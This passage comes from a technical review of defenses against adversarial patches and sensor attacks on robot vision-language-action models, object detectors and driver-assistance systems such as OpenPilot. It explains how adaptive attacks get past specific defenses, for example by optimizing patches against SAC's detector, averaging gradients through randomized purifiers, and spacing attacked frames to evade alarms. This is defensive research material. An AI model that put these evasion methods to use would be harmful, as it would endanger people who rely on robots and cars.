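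PAD and APEX, which search the image for statistical irregularities without using the VLA, did worse than RECLAIM under UADA. PAD had a success rate of 40.83% over the four suites. The team ran APEX only on Object and Goal, where average success was 47.5% with APEX, 59.2% with PAD and 67.5% with RECLAIM.

The team also removed parts of RECLAIM to find out which ones matter:

| Version | Success under UADA |
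|---|---|
| Full RECLAIM | 52.92% |
| No discount for the robot's arm | 50.42% |
| Inpainting as the only edit | 47.92% |
| Gray blending as the only edit | 37.50% |
| All suspect boxes painted over, no trial edits | 7.08% |
| Full search at every step, no reuse of edits | 4.17% |

RECLAIM needs the trial edits. Without them, it painted over every suspect box, and most of what it covered was not the patch. The arm discount contributed little overall. With it, 127 of 240 rollouts succeeded, compared with 121 of 240 without it, a difference well within chance. On the Goal suite, however, success fell from 65% to 53.33% without the discount.

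One likely reason searching at every step did so badly, despite giving the defense the newest information, is that the VLA then receives a differently edited scene from one step to the next. Another is that the running averages cover roughly the last five searches. When the defense searches every 20 steps, that is about 100 steps, long enough for the arm to move around while a patch stays put. Searching at every step shortens this to about five steps, during which almost everything in the scene looks steady. The experiment changed both factors at once, so it can't separate their effects.

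### Long tasks and long pauses

When no patch was present, RECLAIM barely changed the overall success rate, which went from 68.75% to 67.50%. On the Long suite, however, success fell from 50% to 30%, or from ten to six of 20 rollouts. That drop could be chance, but Long success also fell by 25 percentage points in two larger tests with unoptimized patches, so the loss is probably real. A long task gives the defense more opportunities to erase something useful, and one such mistake can make the rollout fail.

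RECLAIM raised the average decision time from 265 ms to 549 ms per control step. PAD took 2,420 ms even after RECLAIM's designers had sped it up, and APEX took 6,264 ms. Most steps with RECLAIM take 263 ms, about as long as with no defense, but a step with a full search takes about 5.9 seconds. A real arm on this hardware would move for five seconds and then stop for almost six. These pauses didn't affect the simulated success rates, but they would matter a great deal for an arm working at a moving conveyor belt or next to a person.

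The team generated every patch in advance, without taking RECLAIM into account, so nobody has yet tested the defense against an adaptive attacker. An obvious first attempt would be a patch that draws little attention, because RECLAIM ignores any box that receives little of it. According to *IAP*, many defenses assume that patches attract attention, although earlier work had contradicted this. The paper's less visible patches got past SAC and five other defenses, including DIFFender. These attacks targeted image classifiers, and it is not yet known whether a patch can mislead a VLA as badly without drawing its attention.

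### Nine ways to clean an image for a detector

More is known about adaptive attacks on object detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares nine empirical and two certified defenses on one dataset, APDE. The team used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to produce 94 patches, and applied each patch to 1,000 images. Most of the patches are meant to hide people from detectors.

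The benchmark measures average precision (AP), which is high when a detector finds most of the people in the images and makes few false detections. The table shows how five of the defenses performed against patches that were not tailored to those defenses. "Lowest AP" is each defense's AP on the combination of detector and attack where it did worst.

| Defense | Average AP with patches | Lowest AP with patches | AP without patches |
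|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74% | not given | 92.70% |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% | 92.70% |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% | 91.41% |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% | 89.41% |
| DIFFender | 56.23% | 11.98% | 86.55% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.58% | 29.55% | 86.64% |

NutNet did best on patched images. It uses a network trained to reproduce only clean images, and masks the parts that the network reproduces badly. It sometimes mistakes ordinary background for a patch, and so loses 3.3 points on clean images. NutNet's masks were less accurate than those of NAPGuard, another of the nine, but it protected the detectors better. A close match between mask and patch, also reported for RECLAIM, is therefore weak evidence of protection. In a test with one patch per scene, the two certified defenses scored about 69% on the YOLOv3 detector, compared with about 87% for NutNet and PAD.

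SAC doesn't reduce detection accuracy on clean images, but it often misses natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog. It marks patch pixels with a small network that its designers trained on patches that look like noise. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, found that SAC located every noise-like patch, but for five of six natural-looking designs it located fewer than 2% of the patches. After the benchmark's team retrained SAC on APDE, which has more varied patches, its AP against one type of patch that was not in the training data rose from 4.17% to 71.29%.

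### Why PAD held up and SAC did not

PAD needs no examples of patches. It uses two clues to find areas that seem foreign to the rest of the image. One comes from JPEG compression, which changes a pasted area differently from its surroundings if their compression histories differ. The other is mutual information, which measures how well the colors in one window of the image predict those in the next. PAD combines the two clues into a heat map. It then uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines objects, to find the edges of the suspicious areas, and paints those areas black.

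Jing and colleagues reason that a patch shares little information with its surroundings, but their published formula gives higher heat-map values to windows that share more. The formula may still work because estimates of shared information from a few pixels are too high for busy textures, and most patches are busy. If so, this part of PAD partly detects texture, which would help explain why PAD also blacks out buildings and people.

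The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes a different adaptive attack for each defense. SAC was easy to bypass because its patch finder is an ordinary neural network. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects both the patch finder and the detector, then optimize a patch that evades the patch finder and misleads the detector. The researchers could not compute gradients through PAD's segmentation step, so they instead made patches that resembled their surroundings. These had little effect on PAD.

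PAD's result has two possible explanations. A patch that must blend in has less freedom to mislead the detector, which would hinder any attacker. But PAD may also have survived because its gradients were hard to calculate, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* warned against trusting such protection. That paper broke several defenses by replacing the steps that block gradients with smooth approximations. The benchmark's attack on PAD did not do this, so an attack that does could still overturn PAD's good result.

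PAD also does less well on images larger than the benchmark's, which are 416 pixels wide. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested it on four sets of high-resolution driving images, where it often missed the patch or found only a small part. On one set, KITTI, the attack's success rate rose from 38.37% before PAD cleaned the images to 50.68% afterward. Printed patches are also harder for PAD to find, because the camera captures and compresses them with the rest of the scene, which weakens the compression clue. In the benchmark's physical tests, many other defenses outperformed PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by PAD's lead author and others, addresses this problem with a method that reasons about what an area depicts before removing it, and reports that the method doubles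 localization accuracy.

Speed is another obstacle. PAD took around 30 seconds per image in the benchmark and four to six seconds in tests by Wang, Ni and colleagues, who developed APEX and describe it in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*. APEX first crops the image around anything that might be a person or other protected object, so that a small patch fills more of the area it searches. It then looks for unusual textures and edges, and repaints the patch instead of blacking it out. APEX withstood three adaptive attacks by its own designers with only a slight loss, but took 7 to 9 seconds per image. Eight graphics cards working on different images at the same time reduced the average to 1.21 seconds. This speeds up the cleaning of a stored collection of images, but doesn't shorten a robot's wait for its current image.

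### What randomness adds

DIFFender uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic images. It looks for areas that don't fit what the model has learned about normal images, then uses the model to repaint them. Because the process involves random numbers, the same patched image gives a slightly different result each time, and a patch adjusted to defeat one run may fail in the next. The benchmark's team thinks this is why their adaptive attack hurt DIFFender less than it hurt NutNet.

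This makes an attack take more computation but doesn't rule it out. An attacker can run the defense many times and average the gradients, which divides the random error by the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred runs cut it to a tenth. Randomness also doesn't help when DIFFender fails to notice a patch, as *IAP*'s results suggest. DIFFender resists adaptive attacks relatively well, but this is of limited use because it performs poorly to begin with. It had the lowest AP on clean images of all nine defenses, and the YOLOv7 detector did better on patched images without it. However, its public code is incomplete, so the benchmark's team had to rebuild parts of it, and the original may perform better.

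### Local gradient smoothing against JackZebra

A car has less time than most robot arms to remove a patch from its camera images. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a removal defense in *Beyond Crash* against JackZebra, an attack in which a car with a screen on its rear drives ahead of the victim. The attacker watches how the victim responds and changes the displayed patch to lead it along a different route. In the CARLA simulator, JackZebra brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes.

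The defense was local gradient smoothing (LGS), which finds areas where brightness changes sharply between neighboring pixels and smooths them. It added 10.7 ms per frame. On 14 short routes, LGS reduced successful hijackings from 13 to 9, but this overstates the protection. In the four additional failed hijackings, the victim followed 98 to 99% of the attacker's route and drifted off only near the end, so a passenger would still have ended up close to the attacker's destination. The attack was also not adapted to LGS.

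The test may say little about LGS itself, though, because the smoothing was extremely weak. Sun and colleagues used a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors, with a width σ of 0.2. If that is in pixels, as is usual, a directly adjacent pixel has a weight of

exp(−1 / (2 × 0.2²)) ≈ 0.000004

relative to the central one. Such a blur changes no pixel by even a hundredth of a brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Sun and colleagues found that brightness changes in the patch were still 10.3 times as strong as in the background after LGS. They attribute this to the way they optimized the patches to withstand changing conditions, but a blur this weak would leave almost any patch intact. Even the four lost hijackings may be chance. If LGS had no effect, four changed results would all go in the same direction one time in eight.

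Stronger smoothing might protect the car better, but it would also remove more detail from road markings and distant signs. Defenses that repaint the image with a diffusion model avoid some of this blurring but take too long. The driving system in this test runs at 20 cycles a second, or 50 ms per cycle, and Sun and colleagues put diffusion-based purification at about 200 ms per frame. Much of that time goes into repeated passes through a large network, which can't run in parallel because each pass needs the result of the previous one.

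If the car waits for each cleaned image, it can update its steering fewer than five times a second. Four processors could take turns processing successive frames and restore the rate of 20 commands a second, but each command would still be based on an image at least 200 ms old. In a bend, the car would correct for a position it had already left, which can make it swing from side to side.

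## Checking consistency across frames and cameras: the AD² detector

A detector that checks whether camera images are trustworthy, without repairing them, can run much faster than a diffusion model. Such a detector can compare images with each other. A real street changes very little between two frames 50 ms apart, and where the views of two cameras overlap, both show the same objects. Many attacks break one of these regularities. Pixel changes calculated for one frame rarely fit the next, and interference with one camera leaves its neighbor's view intact. A sticker in the scene breaks neither regularity, so it is much harder to catch this way.

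### Rebuilding a frame from earlier ones

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) checks the current video frame against a prediction made from earlier frames. It estimates the optical flow, meaning how far each part of the picture has moved since an earlier frame, and adds a little random noise to the flow to make the result harder for an attacker to predict. It then shifts the earlier frame's pixels accordingly, producing a pseudo-frame that should closely resemble the current frame. Finally, it runs the model on both frames and compares the outputs.

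For an object detector, AdvIT takes each box found in the pseudo-frame and looks for the box in the current frame that overlaps it most. It scores the match as

IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them,

and averages the scores. If a box 100 pixels wide moves sideways by 10 pixels, the score is 90/110 = 0.82. If a car appears in the pseudo-frame and nothing overlaps it in the current frame, the score is 0.

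AdvIT separated clean and attacked frames almost perfectly when the attack altered each frame separately. Stronger pixel changes were harder to detect, but using more of the preceding frames helped. For object detection under the strongest changes, the AUC (the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked frame as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one) rose from 83.5% with one preceding frame to 95.15% with five.

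Xiao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which barely changed the detection rate. But the attacker they describe changes only the current frame and can influence the pseudo-frame only by distorting the estimated motion. A printed patch is already in the earlier frame, so the optical flow carries it into the pseudo-frame, where it can mislead the model again. AdvIT took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds per check, and a camera running at 20 frames a second captures eight frames in 0.4 seconds.

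### Checking labels against movement

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves the way its label implies. For example, a screen on the back of a car could make the vehicle behind label that car as a person, but the "person" would then stay in the middle of the lane at 60 km/h, which no pedestrian does. PercepGuard feeds the position, height and width of the object's box in successive frames to a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. The network predicts the object's class from these numbers alone, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label.

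On BDD100K, a collection of real dashcam videos, PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of objects. If errors were independent, a scene with ten objects would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. PercepGuard caught nearly all patches that were not designed to evade it. Patches that were designed to evade it also changed the shape of the bounding box, for example from wide to upright, and PercepGuard caught 85.67% of the largest ones.

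Man and colleagues then gave the network the car's own speed and the object's relative speed, and the detection rate for adaptive patches was 99.35%. The improvement makes sense, but its size is uncertain because the lower figure comes from real videos and the higher one from CARLA. When the attacker could also falsify both speed readings, detection fell to 72.74%.

In road tests with a screen or projector, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two in which both vehicles were moving at about 3 km/h, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. More seriously, PercepGuard can't detect an attack that hides an object, because it then has no box to follow. Man and colleagues also argue that AdvIT is vulnerable to patches that keep the optical flow consistent, but report no test of this.

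### Three cameras and two time steps

PercepGuard needs boxes and labels, which an end-to-end driving model may not produce. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses only the camera images, so it can run alongside any driving model without changing it. It takes images from left, center and right cameras with overlapping views, at the current and previous time steps.

A small image network first condenses each of the six images into 64 numbers. A transformer block, in which every input can influence every other, then compares the three cameras. Another transformer block compares the two time steps. Each block has one layer and an extra input whose output serves as a summary. From these summaries, a final classifier decides whether the current images are clean or show one of three attacks:

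- Poltergeist uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabilizer, which blurs the picture. Sahu and colleagues simulated it by blurring the images.
- SNAL adds faint ghost objects to the digital image, changing each pixel value by at most 4 or 8 parts in 255.
- ESIA uses electromagnetic interference to produce colored strips in the picture.

### What the attacks did to driving

Sahu and colleagues tested the attacks on Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving models that combine cameras with lidar. The attacks changed only the camera images. The models drove a 1.13 km route through dense traffic in CARLA, at 20 steps a second. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor is 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, so a car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6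 = 36.

| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100 | 74.24 |
| Blur | every frame | 0.13 | 1.47 |
| Blur | every 4th | 18 | 26.13 |
| Blur | every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, up to 8/255 | every frame | 5.44 | 50 |
| Ghost objects, up to 8/255 | every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Colored strips, severe | every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Colored strips, severe | every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
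| Colored strips, severe | every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Both models drove very badly under constant blur. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck, even though its lidar still worked. The other results are erratic. Transfuser drove perfectly with severe strips in every 4th frame but scored only 21.6 with strips in every 11th. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one, because in the unattacked run it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues give one result per setting on one route, and the simulated traffic varies between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

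### Perfect detection of familiar attacks

AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, with no missed attacks and no false alarms. CyberDet, an earlier detector, reached 98.1% accuracy and mislabeled 2.5% of the clean samples. An AD² check takes 0.16 ms on a workstation graphics card, and frames are 50 ms apart, so the detector adds almost no delay.

AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples. If the samples were independent, a true rate of up to about 0.17% would still be compatible with this result, and at 20 frames a second that would be about 120 false alarms an hour. The test samples came from a different route than the training samples, but from the same simulator. Rain, glare and dirt on a real lens could blur an image much as Poltergeist does, and so might trigger false alarms.

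Sahu and colleagues' labels also raise doubts about whether AD² relies on consistency at all. The samples include every combination of clean and attacked images at the two time steps, but the correct label depends only on the later images. An attack that affects both time steps may therefore produce matching images labeled "attack", while one that has just stopped produces differing images labeled "clean". The attacks also changed all three cameras' images, so the cameras may have agreed with each other. AD² probably learned to recognize the blur, ghost objects and strips themselves. Sahu and colleagues would have to test the same network with only one camera and one time step to settle this, but their main results include no such test.

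The network was tested on the same three attacks it was trained to recognize, so it may miss others. Sahu and colleagues also tried a statistical method that looks for unusual images without learning the features of each attack. It partly separated the blurred images from the clean ones, but not the images with ghost objects or strips.

The attackers didn't know about AD² either, so the perfect score gives only an upper limit on its security. Sahu and colleagues argue that adapting the attacks would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which are hard to produce amid background noise. That is plausible for the blur and the strips, but it doesn't apply to the ghost objects, because an attacker who can change pixel values directly can also optimize them against the detector.

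AD² also had no control over the car in these tests, so the results don't show whether detection would have prevented collisions. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could switch the car to a backup controller that parks it safely. An attacker who only wants to stop the car could then do so by triggering the alarm.

### Why a printed patch is harder to catch

None of the three attacks used to test AD² was a printed patch. A printed patch, such as a poster on a bus shelter, grows smoothly as the car approaches and moves across the image together with the shelter. If two cameras can see it, both show it in the right place. The images are consistent because the poster is physically there, and only the model's interpretation is wrong. A consistency check can therefore detect the attack only if that interpretation changes from frame to frame or conflicts with other evidence, such as the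 object's speed.

A patch can keep fooling a detector for a long time. In a physical test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, a car approached a pedestrian at about 7 km/h. The detector found the pedestrian with more than 90% confidence when they held a blank sheet of paper, but failed completely when the sheet showed the patch. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) proposes comparing the detected objects with those in an earlier reference frame. This can reveal when a pedestrian vanishes, but if the patch had already hidden the pedestrian in the reference frame, the comparison would show no change.

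Voting over several frames has the same weakness, because the errors Fernandez and colleagues found lasted six to eight samples, or more than three seconds. LeapVAD, one of their three driving models, failed for more than five samples in a row in every trial. They conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop the attack, although they did not run such a vote.

Voting reduces errors only if each sampled frame is more likely to be right than wrong, and the patches made about 75% of the samples wrong. Even if the errors were independent, a majority of five samples would be wrong about 90% of the time, so voting would make the car's decisions worse.

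Some patches have effects that vary from frame to frame. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested several earlier patches on Sparse4D-v3, a detector that combines information from successive frames, and found that combining frames filtered out these effects. An attacker who expects such a detector therefore has a reason to optimize for an error that persists across frames.

*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes an attack that works in the opposite way, by making the model treat consecutive frames as less related. The attack first changes pixels on important objects, then changes moving regions to make the model's internal descriptions of neighboring frames less similar. On BDD100K videos, the second step raised the success rate from 32.6% to 71% on Video-LLaVA and from 45% to 84.2% on Qwen2.5-VL,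 both general-purpose models. It made no difference on Dolphins, a driving model that Fernandez and colleagues also attacked.

An attack counted as successful if the model's description of the video shared less than half its wording with the original description, so these figures could include harmless rephrasings and don't measure dangerous driving. The attack also requires access to the digital video. It disrupts coherence, so a detector such as AdvIT might catch it, but Bin Jahlan and colleagues did not test it against any consistency check.

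### Giving the model several frames

A designer can also build the comparison into the object detector itself by training it on several frames at once. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this protects against patches. The detector takes four frames, half a second apart, and finds the cars in the last one. The researchers optimized a single patch to work on every video and pasted it into all four frames, covering about 1% of each.

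Using four frames as input did not protect the detector. Under attack, its average precision for cars fell from 74.82% to 13.62% on the KITTI driving images, and from 73.20% to 6.20% on nuScenes, a larger dataset. The extra frames did help when the attacker could alter only some of them. With adversarial noise in the oldest frame alone, average precision on KITTI was still 58.46%, compared with 2.08% when all four frames had noise. A printed patch is usually visible in all four frames, so this protection would rarely apply to it.

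Pavlitskaya and colleagues give little evidence for their conclusion that a longer history makes a detector more robust. Accuracy on clean images rises from 52.18% with two frames to 73.20% with four, but they report no scores under attack for the shorter histories or for a detector that sees only one frame.

Adversarial training worked much better. At each training step, the team adjusted a patch in five rounds to make the detector fail, then trained the detector on the result. This made training take five times as long.

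| Dataset and training | No patch | New patch |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, ordinary | 74.82% | 13.62% |
| KITTI, with patches | 66.47% | 52.18% |
| nuScenes, ordinary | 73.20% | 6.20% |
| nuScenes, with patches | 74.04% | 61.89% |
| nuScenes, with noise | 72.24% | 3.51% |

The new patches were optimized against the retrained detectors, so this is a test against an adaptive attacker. The protection lowered precision on clean images by 8.35 percentage points on KITTI and did not lower it on nuScenes. Training on one kind of attack did not reliably protect against another. On nuScenes, the car detector trained on faint noise across the whole image did no better against patches than the ordinary detector, although on KITTI the same training raised average precision under a patch from 13.62% to 42.82%. Noise calculated for one video sequence still removed every detection, whereas the detector still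 found several cars when a patch was made for one sequence. An attacker at the roadside usually can't tailor a patch so closely, because they don't know in advance exactly what the camera will record.

### How long to wait before braking

An attack detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious frames in a row. Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, base the wait on the car's object tracker, which keeps following an object for a few frames after the object detector loses it. They reason that an error too short to affect the tracker does little harm and needs no alarm. Requiring three suspicious frames in a row instead of one raised accuracy against a strong white-box attack from 72.05% to 85.37%. They did not test an adaptive attack.

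The amount of time the frames span matters for safety. Man and colleagues found that PercepGuard needs about five frames, which they say takes 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But the videos they used have only five frames a second, so the first and fifth frames are 0.8 seconds apart. It is unclear whether the network would work as well on five frames taken so close together that objects barely move between them.

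The difference is large for a moving car. A car braking from 60 km/h at 7 m/s² stops in just under 20 m. If it starts braking 0.2 seconds late, it is still traveling at about 25 km/h when it reaches the point where it would have stopped. If it starts 0.8 seconds late, it reaches that point at about 49 km/h.

A higher frame rate doesn't remove this trade-off. The camera captures five frames in less time, but the detector still has to wait more than half a second to ignore a shadow that lasts half a second. To outlast the patches that Fernandez and colleagues tested, it would have to wait more than three seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels over 50 m.

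Requiring three suspicious frames in a row also lets an attacker avoid the alarm by spacing out the attacked frames. Blurring every 11th frame, less than twice a second, cut Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 36. Counting suspicious frames over a few seconds would catch this attack, but isolated false detections would also add up.

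## Emergency braking and other safeguards around an attacked camera model: OpenPilot

An attack detector such as AD² only helps if something else can take over when it raises an alarm. Most new cars have several candidates: the driver, automatic emergency braking, and fixed limits on how hard software may steer or accelerate. These safeguards are meant to keep the attacked model's errors from causing a crash, without changing the model itself. They don't need to recognize a patch, but they must act in time, and some rely on the same camera as the model.

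OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system that owners install in ordinary cars and must supervise at all times. Its maker, comma.ai, publishes the code, so researchers can run the real software in a simulator and add safeguards one at a time.

### From the camera to the brakes

A camera behind the windshield feeds a neural network that predicts the lane lines, the distance and speed of the car ahead, and how sharply to turn. A planner chooses a speed from these predictions, and a controller computes the steering, gas and brake commands. A separate device called the panda then blocks any command outside fixed limits. The car's own emergency braking works independently of OpenPilot's planner, and the driver can take over at any time by pressing the brake pedal.

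In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai explains that OpenPilot's functional safety doesn't depend on the neural network. The limits on OpenPilot's commands apply whatever the network predicts, but they don't distinguish wrong commands from right ones and only make errors more gradual. According to comma.ai's *Safety* page, moving the car 1 m sideways takes 0.9 seconds of maximum steering. A 1.8 m wide car centered in a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side, so a large steering error could take it out of the lane in under a second. But simulations of OpenPilot usually assume that a driver needs 2.5 seconds to react.

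The limits also have a drawback when there is no attack. OpenPilot can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², which prevents violent braking for an imaginary obstacle but means that stopping from 80 km/h takes 71 m, twice the distance needed at 7 m/s². The company warns on its *Limitations* page that OpenPilot may not stop in time when the car ahead stops quickly, and that it sometimes brakes needlessly.

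### Accident rates with each safeguard

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenPilot 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive simulator. The car approached slower traffic at 80 km/h in six scenarios: the car ahead kept a steady speed, sped up, slowed down or braked to a stop; another vehicle cut in; or one of two cars ahead changed lanes.

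The team simulated patches by changing the network's outputs by amounts that earlier studies had produced with real ones. One attack made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 m farther away than it was, with the largest error at close range. Another changed the predicted curvature of the car's path by 3%, and a third combined the two. In effect, the simulated patches always worked, unlike many real ones. But the errors were fixed in advance, so the test did not cover an adaptive attacker.

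The simulated emergency brake calculates the time to collision,

*t* = distance to the car ahead / closing speed,

and brakes harder as *t* falls below three thresholds that depend on the car's speed. Suppose the car is driving at 80 km/h and the car ahead is 19 m away at 48 km/h. The time to collision is 2.1 seconds, below the 2.3-second threshold for full braking. If the attack adds 38 m to the distance, the result is 6.4 seconds, and the brake does nothing.

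The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. Without safeguards, all 120 runs of each attack ended in an accident.

| Safeguards | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Driver | 60.0% | 51.7% | 30.8% |
| Driver and command limits | 55.0% | 54.2% | 61.7% |
| Emergency braking, attacked data | 80.8% | 60.0% | 74.2% |
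| Emergency braking, independent data | 0% | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Driver, limits and braking, attacked data | 49.2% | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| Driver, limits and braking, independent data | 0% | 46.7% | 48.3% |

Emergency braking prevented every accident caused by a false distance when it used independent data, but fewer than one in five when it used the attacked data. Braking also prevented some accidents under the curvature attack, because the car was often heading for the vehicle in front and stopped before it left the lane. In the other runs, quick steering mattered more. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of the curvature accidents, compared with 48.3% at 2.5 seconds and 40% at 3.5 seconds.

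OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, ten of them when the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop. Newer versions may do better. *openpilot 0.10* describes a new training method and better detection of the car ahead, and *openpilot 0.11* introduces another new driving model.

### Which sensor the emergency brake uses

Whether a second sensor is independent of the first depends on the attack. A second camera protects against malware that alters the first camera's images, but both cameras would see a patch on the back of a truck. In that case, the second camera helps only if the same pattern doesn't fool its model. Radar measures the distance to the truck without using the patch's printed colors.

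*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists how emergency braking works in ten car models that OpenPilot supports. Seven use both camera and radar, and the other three vary. Many owners therefore already have radar, but that doesn't guarantee protection. comma.ai's *Integration with Stock Features* says OpenPilot should preserve a car's emergency braking, but Zhou and colleagues note that some models lose it when OpenPilot is installed. In their simulations, collisions still happened when radar was combined with the attacked camera, an approach the next section examines.

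Zhou and colleagues tested a stronger attacker, who alters the camera images while the car is moving. The attacker chooses the moment when a false distance is most dangerous and keeps the changes small enough to avoid alerting the driver. Without safeguards, all 1,000 simulated runs ended in a crash. The driver, command limits and emergency braking with an unaffected camera together prevented 51.3% of the crashes. When emergency braking used the attacked camera or was switched off, the safeguards prevented only 17.4%.

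The independent brake reacted in every run, but often too late, because the car had gradually sped up and closed the gap. This is much worse than the complete protection Chen and colleagues found against false distances. The attacker's adaptation may explain part of the difference, but this test also used a higher speed, 97 km/h, and an older version of OpenPilot.

In a test with a real Lexus, the attack made the car hit a dummy vehicle even though emergency braking was active. The warning came only 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact. The dummy was a plastic pipe frame with a picture of a car on the back. Plastic reflects radar weakly, so the test may understate how well radar-based braking would work behind a real car.

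### Safeguards that get in each other's way

Chen and colleagues found that under the combined attack, adding the other safeguards (command limits and independent emergency braking) raised the accident rate from 30.8% with the driver alone to 48.3%. They attribute the increase to emergency braking taking priority over the driver, who might have avoided the accident by steering.

The paper's figures suggest another cause. The accident rate rose to 61.7% when only the command limits were added, and emergency braking then lowered it. Chance probably doesn't explain the rise, because the driver alone did about equally well in separate tests with reaction times between 1 and 2.5 seconds. The simulated limits may have restricted the driver's corrections as well as OpenPilot's commands, whereas in a real car the driver's braking doesn't pass through the panda.

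A backup controller can also replace one kind of accident with another. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to take over when its commands differed from OpenPilot's for long enough, and they gave the network unattacked sensor data. Under the false-distance attack, it cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.8% of runs, up from 17.5%.

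### Needless stops with a simple backup

Control engineers usually prefer a backup simple enough to verify. In a design called Simplex, a complex controller drives and a simple one takes over when the situation becomes dangerous. *Perception Simplex* (2022) applies this idea to obstacle detection. A lidar program that uses geometry instead of a neural network checks for obstacles the driving model has missed and stops the car if necessary.

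The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the program's settings. Low obstacles are certain to be seen only at close range, so the guarantee holds only if the car drives slowly enough to stop within that range. It also assumes that the obstacles don't move toward the car and that the lidar works correctly, which excludes lidar spoofing.

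In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this backup stops a car needlessly. In the CARLA simulator, they made a driving model ignore a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs without the backup and in none with the backup. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car could safely drive past, but the backup stopped it in nine of ten runs. Each run ended when the car stopped, so a real car might have continued after a delay.

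The improved version uses the driving model's lane predictions to judge whether an obstacle is in the way. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the car only releases the accelerator. This cut the needless stops from nine to three. The runs that finished took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds without a backup.

The improvement makes the backup less secure. Bansal and colleagues prove that it still protects against missed obstacles as long as the lane predictions are correct. That assumption is reasonable for accidental faults, which may affect one prediction and not the other. But an attacker could try to corrupt both with one patch, so that the model misses an obstacle and the backup places it in the wrong lane. The original version would still stop the car, because it doesn't use the model's lane predictions.

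### Correcting a false distance: RACF

A safeguard can also correct the distance before the brakes use it, which avoids stopping the car at every disagreement. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, tested this on a small laboratory car with a depth camera and a lidar. A general-purpose forecasting model predicts the next distances from recent ones, and a small network uses the forecast to calculate a correction Δ to the camera's distance *d*. The system then outputs

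*d*ₒᵤₜ = *d* + *w*Δ,

where *w* rises from 0 to 1 as the disagreement between camera and lidar grows from a lower to an upper threshold. For example, let the thresholds be 0.2 and 0.6 m, with *w* rising in a straight line between them. If the sensors disagree by 0.4 m, *w* is 0.5 and the system applies half the correction.

The lidar triggers the correction but doesn't supply the distance, because its readings were too inaccurate on this car. Below the lower threshold, the camera's distance passes through unchanged. This avoids harm when nobody attacks, but it lets an attacker shift the distance by a small amount, which Tsai and colleagues did not test.

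In the driving trials, the car had to stop at a stop sign while a patch hid the sign from the detector for 0.5 to 3 seconds. The published results list 30 stops for each condition, but the description of the trials implies only 20.

| Condition | Successful stops | Braking delay in successful stops |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 of 30 | 0.165 s |
| Attack, no defense | 5 of 30 | 2.65 s |
| Attack, RACF | 24 of 30 | 0.19 s |

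Without the defense, the attack succeeded half the time when it lasted 0.5 seconds, 90% of the time at one second and every time at three seconds. Tsai and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the defended car, but most of its six failures occurred in three-second attacks. The forecast becomes less useful the longer the camera goes without a valid reading.

The patch also appeared only after the car had recognized the sign, so RACF had earlier distances to work from. A sticker that hides the sign from the start would leave RACF with nothing to correct. The patch worked only when it covered at least 90% of the sign, and a blank sheet of that size might have had the same effect.

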